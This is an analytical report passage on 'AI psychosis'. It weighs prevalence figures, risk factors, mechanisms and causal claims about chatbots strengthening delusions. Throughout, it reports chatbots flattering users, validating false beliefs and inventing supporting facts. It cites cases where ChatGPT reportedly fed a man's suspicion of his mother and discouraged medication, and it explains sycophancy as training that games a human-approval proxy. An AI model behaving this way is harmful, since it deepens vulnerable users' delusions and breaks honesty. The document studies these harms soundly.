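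### What the companies' figures measure

AI companies can see conversations that never lead to a hospital visit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency appear in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes. The calculation is simple:

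0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The Decoder and others reported the figure of 560,000, which is alarming but doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made delusional. It could include a woman who tells ChatGPT that she hears voices and follows its advice to see a doctor, as well as a man whose delusion ChatGPT has encouraged for weeks. Schizophrenia alone affects about three in 1,000 people worldwide. At that rate, 2.4 million ChatGPT users would have it regardless of what ChatGPT wrote to them.

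Low base rates add to the difficulty. When very few people in a population have a condition, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million users are having an emergency, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 1,090 users, of whom about 1,000 are not having an emergency. A company that counted the flags would report a rate of 0.11%, when the true rate was 0.01%.

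OpenAI explains the same problem in a footnote and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real emergencies. It does not give its system's error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.07% for them. The true share could be much lower, or higher if the system misses many people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

Anthropic's figure is closer to the subject of this report because it concerns what its chatbot, Claude, wrote. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic says came from one week in December 2025. A language model set aside purely technical conversations and rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", from none to severe. It rated about one conversation in 1,300 as severe, which would be roughly 1,150 of the 1.5 million.

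Confirming a delusional belief counts as severe, but so does confirming, without caveats, a user's guess that they have a rare disease. Many of the people in these conversations probably had no delusion. The researchers also could not follow users to see whether a reply distorted their beliefs, so they rated whether it could. Anthropic does describe about 50 instances in which users seemed to have adopted elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most did not express regret.

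| Estimate | What it counts | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients whose chatbot use brought on or worsened psychotic symptoms | 215,712 mental health patients | About 40 months | 0.013% |
| Central Denmark | Patients whose delusions seemed to worsen with chatbot use | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Nearly 3 years | 0.02% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users active that week | One week | 0.07% |
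| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality | 1.5 million Claude conversations | One week | 0.08% |

These percentages should not be ranked against one another, because they measure different things. They don't show, for example, that psychosis linked to chatbots is five times as common among ChatGPT users as among Vanderbilt's patients, since the hospital studies count people in whom a clinician noted both an illness and chatbot use, while OpenAI counts signs of illness alone. OpenAI's weekly figures also can't be added up over a year, since someone who is ill for ten weeks may appear in all ten. Anthropic counts conversations, so a person who opens thirty chats about the same conspiracy may be counted thirty times. The Danish researchers found potential harm of any kind in 38 patients, or 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's figure by coincidence.

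Anthropic also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from a different sample, the conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic can't say whether the increase came from people using Claude differently or from different people sending ratings.

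### Grading the risk factors

To show that something is a risk factor, researchers have to compare people who came to harm with similar people who did not. Most of the patients in the detailed case reports had lost sleep, but we would also need to know how many people stay up all night with a chatbot and remain well. Researchers have made comparisons of any kind for only a few of the suspected risk factors.

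| Factor | Comparison | Cases | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First episode of psychosis | Hospital records | Several detailed reports | Moderate |
| High risk of psychosis | Survey of young adults | Few | Weak to moderate |
| Very heavy use | Indirect, from the same survey | Most well-documented cases | Weak |
| Youth | Hospital records | Teenagers to people in their sixties | Weak |
| Isolation and dependence | Indirect, from ratings of conversations | Many | Weak |
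| Bipolar disorder | None | Danish records, case reports and a lawsuit | Cases only |
| Schizophrenia | None by diagnosis | Press and clinical accounts | Cases only |
| Sleep loss | None | Most detailed reports | Cases only |
| Drugs | None | Several detailed reports | Cases only |
| Bereavement | None | A few | Cases only |

The grades apply only to chatbot cases. Sleep loss and some drugs can make a person ill without a chatbot, but nobody knows whether either also makes using a chatbot more dangerous.

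### First episodes and people at high risk

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of 28 (29%) patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 3 of 17 (18%) neutral users. The p values for these two comparisons were 0.03 and 0.006 (Лищук, 2026, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*). A p value of 0.03 means that if the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a hundred.

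The first comparison is fragile. If just one of the 17 patients had had an earlier episode, the p value would have risen to about 0.06 on a standard test for small samples, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The comparison with neutral users is more robust but involves even fewer people.

There are also less worrying explanations. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, clinicians often ask the family in detail what has changed, and may learn about chatbot use that the family would not mention after many admissions. The AI psychosis group was also younger, and younger people may use chatbots more. The group was more likely to have a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, but doctors often use this label while an illness is still unclear, so this probably reflects the same finding.

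Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, thinks people in early psychosis really are more vulnerable. Early psychosis is confusing, and she told Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers". A chatbot can supply an explanation at any hour. Someone who has been ill for years may already have an explanation from their doctors, or a well-developed delusion. Her account fits the numbers, but the records cannot show what patients were looking for.

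In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) looked at people who might be at an earlier stage. They surveyed 1,003 young adults in the United States and sorted those who had used generative AI into two groups, based on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these caused. The 267 people with higher scores were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they were more likely to use it intensively. Their odds were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high on measures such as using it for more than half an hour a day or having at least six conversations a day. They were also more likely to seek emotional support from it and to describe it as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

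People in the high-scoring group reported more interactions with AI that involved possible delusions. Depending on the question, between 13% and 31% of them reported such interactions. These rates are far higher than any in the hospital records, but they are self-reported, and a delusion-like experience can be fleeting. The high-scoring group made up 28% of the AI users, a far larger share than will ever develop a psychotic illness. People who report odd experiences on one questionnaire are also likely to report them on another, whether or not they use a chatbot.

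The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether AI use made anyone's experiences more unusual. It found that people who may be prone to psychosis use chatbots heavily and often treat them as companions. If chatbots do strengthen false beliefs, the people who would be most affected already use them more than others do.

### Heavy use, youth and isolation

Nearly all the well-known cases involve very large amounts of conversation. Torous lists exchanging thousands of messages as a real risk, along with believing that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps talking to it by voice. He adds that these features are often present in cases of harm but do not mean that harm will follow.

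There is little evidence that heavier chatbot use carries more risk, because hardly anyone has measured how much people use chatbots. Abesadze and colleagues include a clinical commentary about repeated, immersive use among people vulnerable to psychosis, but their table notes that its intensity was "not systematically quantified". The survey links heavy use to a high psychosis-risk score, not to illness. Sarma suggests that heavy use can be an early symptom, which could also explain the pattern, since a person who is becoming manic may well chat through the night. Heavy use is a reasonable warning sign either way, but we don't know whether cutting down would have kept anyone well.

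The evidence on youth has a similar problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that schizophrenia and related illnesses usually begin in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI the most. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites figures from RAND, a research organisation, showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, compared with 13% of those aged 12 to 21.

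Because of this overlap, some people who use AI will develop psychosis by coincidence. Among 1,000 people aged 18 to 21 who develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to AI, about 220 would have asked it for mental health advice if they used it like others their age. Some would have discussed their strange new thoughts with it, and their conversations might look much like the ones in the case reports.

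The Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were younger than the other groups (p = 0.02), but this may be because a larger share of them were having a first episode. Many of the people in press reports and lawsuits are middle-aged, such as the 50-year-old father in Northern Ireland and the 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles. Youth therefore matters mostly because psychosis tends to begin at that age, and there is little evidence that chatbots affect young people differently from older people.

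Isolation appears in many accounts, including those of the lonely 13-year-old in London and the young man who spent his evenings with Noah. The Anthropic study comes closest to a comparison. It rated conversations for the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. The more severe each of these was, the greater the predicted potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions. However, the same language model rated both the user's state and the potential for harm from the same conversation, so a dramatic exchange may have raised both ratings.

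Isolation can also result from the problem. Sheffield worries that chatbots lead people to talk less to others, and early psychosis often makes people withdraw anyway.

### Risk factors known only from cases

Østergaard urges caution for anyone with a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible advice, but neither hospital study shows that people with these diagnoses are more likely to come to harm than other psychiatric patients who use chatbots equally often. The Danish researchers found a few patients whose mania seemed to worsen. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how many of the region's patients with bipolar disorder used chatbots without trouble.

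The Vanderbilt results suggest that patients with an established psychotic illness are less prominent among the chatbot cases than those in a first episode. This does not mean chatbots are safe for them. People with long-standing schizophrenia may use chatbots less, or their clinicians may regard another delusion as unremarkable and not ask where it came from. Caution is still warranted because of the harm a relapse can do and because of reports that chatbots have discouraged patients from taking medication.

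The evidence on sleep loss, drugs and bereavement is harder to interpret because these factors often occur together. Sakata noted sleep loss and drug use among his patients, and has written that some had also recently lost a job. Pierre and colleagues describe Ms. A, who was looking for her dead brother after a night without sleep. Psychosis often follows a shock in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Michigan Medicine's examples of such shocks include a first encounter with a strong drug, a breakup, and the sudden death of a loved one or pet.

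Bereavement has the weakest support of the three, because only a handful of cases involve it. It might still matter with chatbots in particular, because a chatbot can offer the hope of talking to the dead person again, as ChatGPT did for Ms. A.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities and pattern of use act together with the chatbot's faults, such as sycophancy. If they are right, studies that examine one factor at a time could miss most of the danger. For example, two sleepless nights might do much less harm to someone writing code with a chatbot than to someone asking it about a dead relative. Testing the proposal would take many more than 28 patients.

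### People with no known history

Most members of the Human Line Project report no psychiatric history, and most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode. This does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Seventeen of the Vanderbilt patients were in a first episode, but the raters considered the chatbot a catalyst in only three cases, so in at least fourteen first episodes they did not think it had started the illness. In most of these, they probably thought it had worsened symptoms that had already begun.

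The AI psychosis group did not differ significantly from the other groups in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts, which suggests that some of the first-episode patients had already been treated for other mental health conditions, as Ms. A had. But the groups were so small that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

The three catalyst cases are also no basis for calculating a healthy person's risk. Three out of 215,712 is about one in 72,000, but all of those people were receiving mental health care. A healthy person enters a hospital's records only after becoming ill, so the right denominator is all the chatbot users in the area the hospital serves. Nobody has counted them or recorded how much they use chatbots.

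Sarma told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". Nobody can check for such a vulnerability in advance, because there is no blood test or scan for it and most people who develop schizophrenia have no parent with the illness. Users with no personal or family history of mental illness can take some comfort from the low numbers in the hospital records, but they can't conclude from their history alone that they are not at risk.

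## How could a chatbot strengthen a false belief?

Explanations of how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief usually combine something the software does, such as agreeing too readily, with something the user does, such as treating that agreement as evidence. Nobody has confirmed a complete explanation in any patient. The individual steps have better support, from studies of language models, experiments with volunteers and older research on psychosis.

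### Why chatbots agree

Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score sample replies, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to the people who score a chatbot's replies during training. People enjoy validation and prefer information that supports what they already think, so a rater who asks about her own business plan will probably score praise higher than a reply that points out a flaw. This can happen even if no engineer wants flattery. The score is a proxy for what the developers care about, such as accuracy and the user's long-term wellbeing, and training raises the score even when that doesn't serve those goals. Dohnány and colleagues compare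 this to treating citation counts as a measure of a scholar's contribution.

Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training models to sound more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic unless it corrects for this.

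### How a conversation builds on itself

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so what the user typed an hour ago still affects the next reply. If most of the conversation is about a secret mission, the next reply will most likely be about the mission too. Even a stray word can affect the reply. In an example from Augustin and colleagues, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", although liking yellow is almost no evidence of a man's job.

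A chatbot's earlier replies also influence its later ones. Once it has written that a restaurant receipt contains a code, it tends to stay consistent with that claim. When Mehta and colleagues modelled the 19 donated chat logs, this was the strongest of the four influences they measured.

Starting a new conversation normally clears the old text, but many chatbots now store details about the user and bring them into later sessions. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chatbot with little memory seems to give isolated answers, while one with more memory can bring back earlier themes and seem more reliable. When a chatbot repeats a theory that the user typed in an earlier session, the user could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

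A chatbot can invent facts that seem to support a false belief. A made-up study or calculation gives the user something besides the chatbot's approval to show a sceptical relative. The belief may also be harder to doubt because the chatbot is usually right about other things. People soon stop trusting a source that is always wrong, but they keep some trust in a chatbot that recently gave them good advice about a tax form. Morrin and colleagues describe an older computer model in which advisers who were inconsistently trustworthy were more likely to leave simulated decision-makers with beliefs that were false, certain and hard to correct.

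Role-play can also strengthen a false belief, because a language model can write as almost any character and a user may start a role-play without meaning to. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it would say if it were secretly conscious. It writes a speech as a conscious machine, and that speech then influences its next reply. The screen may not show where the fiction stops. Ms. A, the San Francisco patient looking for her dead brother, had asked ChatGPT for "magical realism energy", and its later replies about digital resurrection looked no different from its factual answers.

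Some models may drift towards spiritual themes without much prompting. When Anthropic let copies of its Claude 4 models talk to each other freely, 90% to 100% of the conversations turned to spiritual or meditative language within about 30 turns, according to Morrin and colleagues. No human took part, so this doesn't show that models drift the same way with users, who usually want something more specific than an open-ended chat.

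### What the user contributes

Psychological theories of delusion often start with salience, the sense that something is important and deserves attention. In psychosis, people can feel this about the wrong things, so that a chance remark or a number plate seems full of personal meaning. Researchers call this aberrant salience and link it to the brain chemical dopamine. A delusion can then explain to the person why everything feels so significant. Marta, the invented bookkeeper who thought that adverts carried messages from her manager, had to work out the messages herself, but a chatbot could have suggested a meaning for every advert she described.

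In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) summarise research linking delusions to reaching conclusions on little evidence and having difficulty taking in evidence against an emerging belief. People prone to psychosis may also need less convincing to accept an implausible explanation. A chatbot's confident, well-organised reply could be enough to convince them, even if it contains nothing another person could check.

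Other people would normally slow this process down. Marta's sister doubted the theory about the phone, which helped for a while. Someone who is isolated doesn't hear such doubts, and a chatbot can deepen the isolation by offering company without the risk of rejection. Dohnány and colleagues think this may particularly attract people with social anxiety. Unlike a human listener, a chatbot doesn't get tired or irritated and end the conversation, so the user may keep talking instead of sleeping. Losing sleep makes it harder to control thoughts and emotions and to revise beliefs.

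Morrin and colleagues bring these influences together by treating a chatbot's replies as testimony. The more weight someone gives a reply relative to what they already believe, the more it changes their mind. A chatbot's warmth, memory and fluent voice may all increase that weight. Drugs that raise dopamine activity might do the same, which could help explain why some early cases involved people taking stimulants or medication for Parkinson's disease. This explanation is speculative, because people who take these drugs may differ from other users in many ways.

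They cite a finding that users were more likely to take a chatbot's advice if they considered it intelligent, and that this mattered more than whether they considered it conscious. This complicates the common idea that people fall for a chatbot's claims because they think it is alive. If the finding also holds for people in a delusional spiral, the belief in a sentient AI that appears throughout the donated logs may matter less for persuasion than the ordinary belief that the chatbot knows a lot.

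Much of the research on hasty inference and salience concerns people with psychotic illness, so it may not apply to users who were well beforehand. Augustin and colleagues think susceptibility to conspiracy theories or cults may be a better comparison for those users.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues propose a theory they call bidirectional belief amplification, in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's reinforce each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes more confident and states the suspicion more strongly. That statement becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot's next reply tends to go further too. Attachment to the chatbot can grow in the same way, since a user who feels understood may confide in it more and see other people less.

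To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each ten-turn conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no link.

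The simulation shows that a loop can form between two language models, but it is weak evidence about people. The model playing the user had the same tendency as the chatbot to continue whatever came before. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, to imitate what a long conversation might produce. Some of the drift that the theory is supposed to explain therefore came from their instructions.

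The name of the theory is also misleading. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", traditionally describes a person with psychosis passing a delusion to someone close to them. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot is not psychotic and so has no delusion to pass on. Augustin and colleagues agree that the comparison is only a metaphor, but think it captures how two parties can drift away from reality when neither corrects the other. The loop does not depend on the metaphor, because it requires only that each side's messages influence the other's.

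### How agreement passes for evidence

A small calculation shows how quickly agreement can strengthen a belief if the user misjudges what it is worth. Suppose that Marta, early on, thinks there is a 10% chance that her phone is listening to her. She asks a chatbot, which agrees. She assumes that it would be twice as likely to agree if she were right as if she were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

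new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

A 10% chance equals odds of 1 to 9. If she rewords the question slightly and gets the same answer, she doubles the odds again.

| Times the chatbot has agreed | Odds that she is right | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
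| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, the two chances are equal, so her belief should stay at 10% however many times it agrees. Even if it agreed with true ideas 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time, five separate agreements would raise her belief only to about 13%.

Marta's arithmetic is correct, but she mistakenly treats the chatbot's agreement as evidence, as she might a candid friend's. Someone who gives its replies more weight will become confident in a false belief faster. If Marta had quadrupled the odds each time, her belief would have reached 88% after three agreements.

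Batista and Griffiths analyse a subtler version of this mistake, in which the chatbot supplies examples. A user forms a theory, tells the chatbot, and receives an example chosen to fit it. The user assumes that the example is a fair sample of the world. Averaged over many users and the theories they might hold, the first such example leaves belief exactly where it was:

average of p(theory | old evidence, new example) = p(theory | old evidence)

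A user who keeps receiving examples that fit the same theory becomes more and more certain of it, even though the users as a group learn nothing about the world.

One experiment tested how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2, 8, 14, which fits only the real rule, would have shown them that the guess was wrong.

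Only 5.9% of people using the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. Results were similar for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by about as much. People did no worse with a version that was instructed to praise them but not told which sequences to show (11.8%), which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the flattery.

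The random-sequence group also had the most people who didn't finish, which could have exaggerated the gap. Most participants spent about five minutes on a puzzle they had no reason to care about. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can leave ordinary people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, but it didn't make anybody delusional.

### A perfect reasoner with a flattering chatbot

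In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether careful reasoning would protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. They simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they are.

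In each round, the user states an opinion chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one of them. The user then updates their belief.

An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up. It does not favor either view and will support the opposite one if the user changes their mind. The researchers varied how often the bot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

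They define a delusional spiral as a rise in the user's confidence in the false claim, and a catastrophic spiral as one in which that confidence reaches at least 99%. If the user trusts the bot, each report for the false claim multiplies their odds that it is true by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each report against it divides those odds by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% therefore passes 99% after receiving 12 more reports for the claim than against it.

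Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot. They were significantly more common even when the bot was sycophantic in only one round in ten. When it was sycophantic in every round, half the users became almost certain of the false claim. The other half became almost certain of the true one, but only by luck, because the bot's reports no longer depended on the evidence. A bot that made things up at random also caused some spirals, but the sycophantic bot caused more because its inventions always matched what the user had just said.

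Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to true statements. Spirals became less common, and their rate rose much more gradually with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's description of the charts in *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Spirals still occurred because the bot could choose which truth to report. For example, given one headline about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and another about a child who had a severe allergic reaction, the bot would tell a worried user only about the child.

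Warning the user helped far more. The warned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports and estimates from the conversation how often it does so. PPC Land notes that the charts for warned users stop at 1.5%, while those for trusting users go up to 60%. The remaining risk was greatest with moderate sycophancy. Warned users soon recognize a bot that always flatters, but one that flatters a third of the time also provides real information, so they can't simply ignore it. Also limiting the bot to true statements slightly increased the risk for warned users, probably because selective truths are harder to spot than inventions.

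Chandra and colleagues emphasise that neither remedy eliminates spirals, but a fall from as much as 50% to under 1.5% is a very large improvement. Real warnings would probably achieve much less, because the simulated user knows the bot's exact strategy and never forgets it. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but carried on using it. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and didn't mind it.

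Chandra and colleagues present their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a chatbot's influence. This holds only if real people have no other source of information. The simulated user cannot ask a sister or a doctor, and a worse reasoner who can may well do better. It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are, as the model defines sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on a study that tested whether chatbots gave in to users on medical and mathematical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, the chatbots in that study changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

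A more basic limitation is that the model explains how someone becomes confident in a false belief, but not why a delusion stays fixed. The simulated user would abandon the false claim after enough honest evidence, however certain they had become, much as Brooks did after consulting Gemini. Marta, in her third month, takes every objection as further proof, and explaining that also requires something like the biases that psychiatrists study.

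### Three broader accounts

Treuer and Incze start from the user's dependence on the chatbot rather than the chatbot's agreement with the user. They treat heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like problem gaming, in which someone needs more and more of an activity, struggles to stop and neglects other parts of life. Their example is a 30-year-old software developer with a small child, an unhappy marriage and no psychiatric history. Over several months, she came to spend several hours a day, often late at night, using a chatbot for emotional support. Its replies were so close to what she wished her husband would say that she became convinced he was secretly writing them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, better sleep, psychotherapy and less time on the chatbot.

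In this case, the chatbot was kind to the patient and her delusion explained the kindness, so the chatbot did not have to endorse any false belief. If the addiction account is right, a chatbot could therefore be dangerous even if it never agreed with anything untrue, and cutting down would help even if its replies stayed the same. People would also be distressed when they stopped using it. Treuer and Incze list such distress as a typical feature of addiction but do not describe it in this patient. Without evidence of it, her growing use might equally have been a response to loneliness or an early sign of illness, as they acknowledge.

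Olisaeloka and colleagues give more weight to combinations of factors. They argue that useful everyday help builds trust, the user starts to confide, and a chatbot that both flatters and invents facts turns a vulnerable person's idea into a detailed story. The user then becomes preoccupied with one theme and withdraws from other people, which leads to more use. They expect the danger to be greater when a user has several vulnerabilities at once, and they expect that reducing invented facts would help even if the chatbot stayed just as agreeable. They also expect people who understand AI poorly to be at higher risk, but the software developer and Ms. A do not fit that prediction well.

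In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues published a third account, the amplification spiral. They distinguish sycophancy from two other chatbot behaviours, mirroring the user's style and building new material out of the user's life. In one example of mirroring, a Gemini user wrote in a panic that he couldn't reach his AI partner, and the chatbot's usually long replies became short and urgent like his. In an example of building new material, Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother reacted angrily when he switched off a shared printer, and ChatGPT reportedly suggested that her response fitted someone protecting a "surveillance asset". This gave him a new reason to suspect her, which goes well beyond agreeing with him.

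Augustin and colleagues' account predicts that a less agreeable chatbot could still strengthen a false belief if it mirrored the user's language and drew on their history. Researchers could test this with harmless beliefs by keeping agreement constant while switching memory or mirroring on and off. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established a causal link and offer the spiral only as a hypothesis to test, although Dupré covered their paper under the headline *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*.

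More than one of these accounts could be right, and different patients may fit different ones. Dated chat logs could help distinguish the accounts. The addiction account fits best if hours of use increase before the belief grows stronger, while the other two also require the chatbot to have added something to the belief. Morrin and colleagues say that heavier use often seems to come before stronger conviction, but that it may itself be an early symptom, which would produce the same sequence.

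## Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

Chatbots probably worsen some delusions that have already begun. The evidence that they start psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker, although nobody has ruled this out. People who argue about whether "AI causes psychosis" often mean different things by it, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

### Four claims about cause

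Suppose Marta, a hypothetical bookkeeper, spent every evening in February talking to a chatbot about the adverts on her phone, and was in hospital with a fixed delusion by the end of March. Whether the chatbot caused this depends on what would have happened without it. If she would never have become ill, the chatbot started the psychosis. If she would have become ill in September, it brought the illness forward. If she would have become ill in March anyway but recovered sooner, it prolonged the illness. If her illness would have taken the same course, the chatbot only supplied content for the delusion.

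The Danish student is the strongest case for a chatbot starting psychosis. He had no earlier illness, no affected relatives and no drug use beyond a little alcohol. Few of the Vanderbilt patients resemble him. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report that 25 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Seventeen of the 28 were in a first psychotic episode, so at least 14 of those 17 had a history of medication. Some of the prescriptions may have been for the episode itself, but most of these patients probably had an earlier mental health problem.

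*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that a chatbot could make psychosis start earlier by keeping a vulnerable person awake and away from other people. This claim is hard to test because it fits almost every case history. If a woman becomes ill at 22, her case doesn't show whether she would otherwise have become ill at 24 or never. Even a two-year delay would matter to her, since it might give her time to finish a degree.

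The claim that chatbots worsen or prolong delusions has the most direct support, because it does not depend on knowing when an illness would have begun without the chatbot. The London patient refused an antipsychotic and cited ChatGPT's advice. The Vanderbilt raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of 28 cases. Østergaard told Aarhus University that chatbots appear to "contribute significantly to the consolidation" of grandiose delusions and paranoia.

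The best evidence for the claim that chatbots supply only the content of delusions is the long history of delusions about radio and television, along with the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Psychiatrists have also long known that contradicting a delusion rarely removes it, so agreeing with one may not have much effect either. But a belief could resist objections and still grow with encouragement. A chatbot also seems to supply more than content when it gives the user a new reason for suspicion, as ChatGPT reportedly did when it told Stein-Erik Soelberg what his mother's anger about a printer might mean.

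Different claims may be true of different patients, and one patient's chatbot may have both brought an illness forward and made it last longer.

### Heavy use as an early symptom

Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use can be an early sign of mania. If so, we would expect a chat log full of all-night sessions in the week before a hospital admission even if the chatbot had not affected the person's health.

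Early psychosis may also lead people to look for explanations. The scoping review cites research showing that people in a first episode often type questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines, and many people now ask a chatbot such questions instead. This could explain why first episodes are so common among the Vanderbilt cases, even if the chatbot didn't start any of them.

The survey by Buck and Maheux only partly fits this explanation. Among young adults who had used generative AI, 22% of those with high psychosis-risk scores used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The abstract also says the high-scoring group was more likely to have sessions longer than half an hour, but the paper's table shows 13% against 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with more symptoms used chatbots more often, but not clearly for longer at a time,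 whereas the case reports describe very long conversations.

Morrin and colleagues found that 15.7% of the 185 reports from the Human Line Project mentioned lost sleep and 13.0% mentioned compulsive use. If mania were behind most of these cases, more of the reports would probably mention lost sleep. But the reports are short, and a relative describing someone's belief that a machine is conscious may not think to mention sleep.

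Knowing whether the chatbot use or the delusion came first would give only limited evidence about cause. The Danish student uploaded 200 pages of his diary to a chatbot and asked for a psychological assessment about a month before his family noticed a change. But families often notice late, and psychotic illnesses commonly begin with a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms before the full illness. The upload and request could themselves have been an early sign.

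Causation can also run in both directions. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the illness. This would support the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis but weaken the claim that they start it.

### The rise after GPT-4o

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with documented sycophancy in that model, but that their study design cannot establish causation. About 57% of the period they searched came after the release, so at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after it. The chance of 24 or more would have been about one in 800, so the number of recorded cases almost certainly rose.

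The number of users rose too. ChatGPT started from zero at the end of November 2022. Buck and Maheux put it at 700 million users in July 2025, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give 900 million weekly users by February 2026. A straight line from zero passes close to both figures. Suppose that growth followed this line and that every user had the same small risk throughout. The release came 17.4 months into a search period of 40.5 months, so:

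share of cases after the release = 1 − (17.4 ÷ 40.5)² ≈ 0.82

0.82 × 28 ≈ 23 cases

Growth in users could therefore explain almost the whole pattern, even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than the models before it. If ChatGPT grew slowly at first and faster later, the expected number would be higher still. Clinicians also had more reason to write about chatbots after the press reports of 2025.

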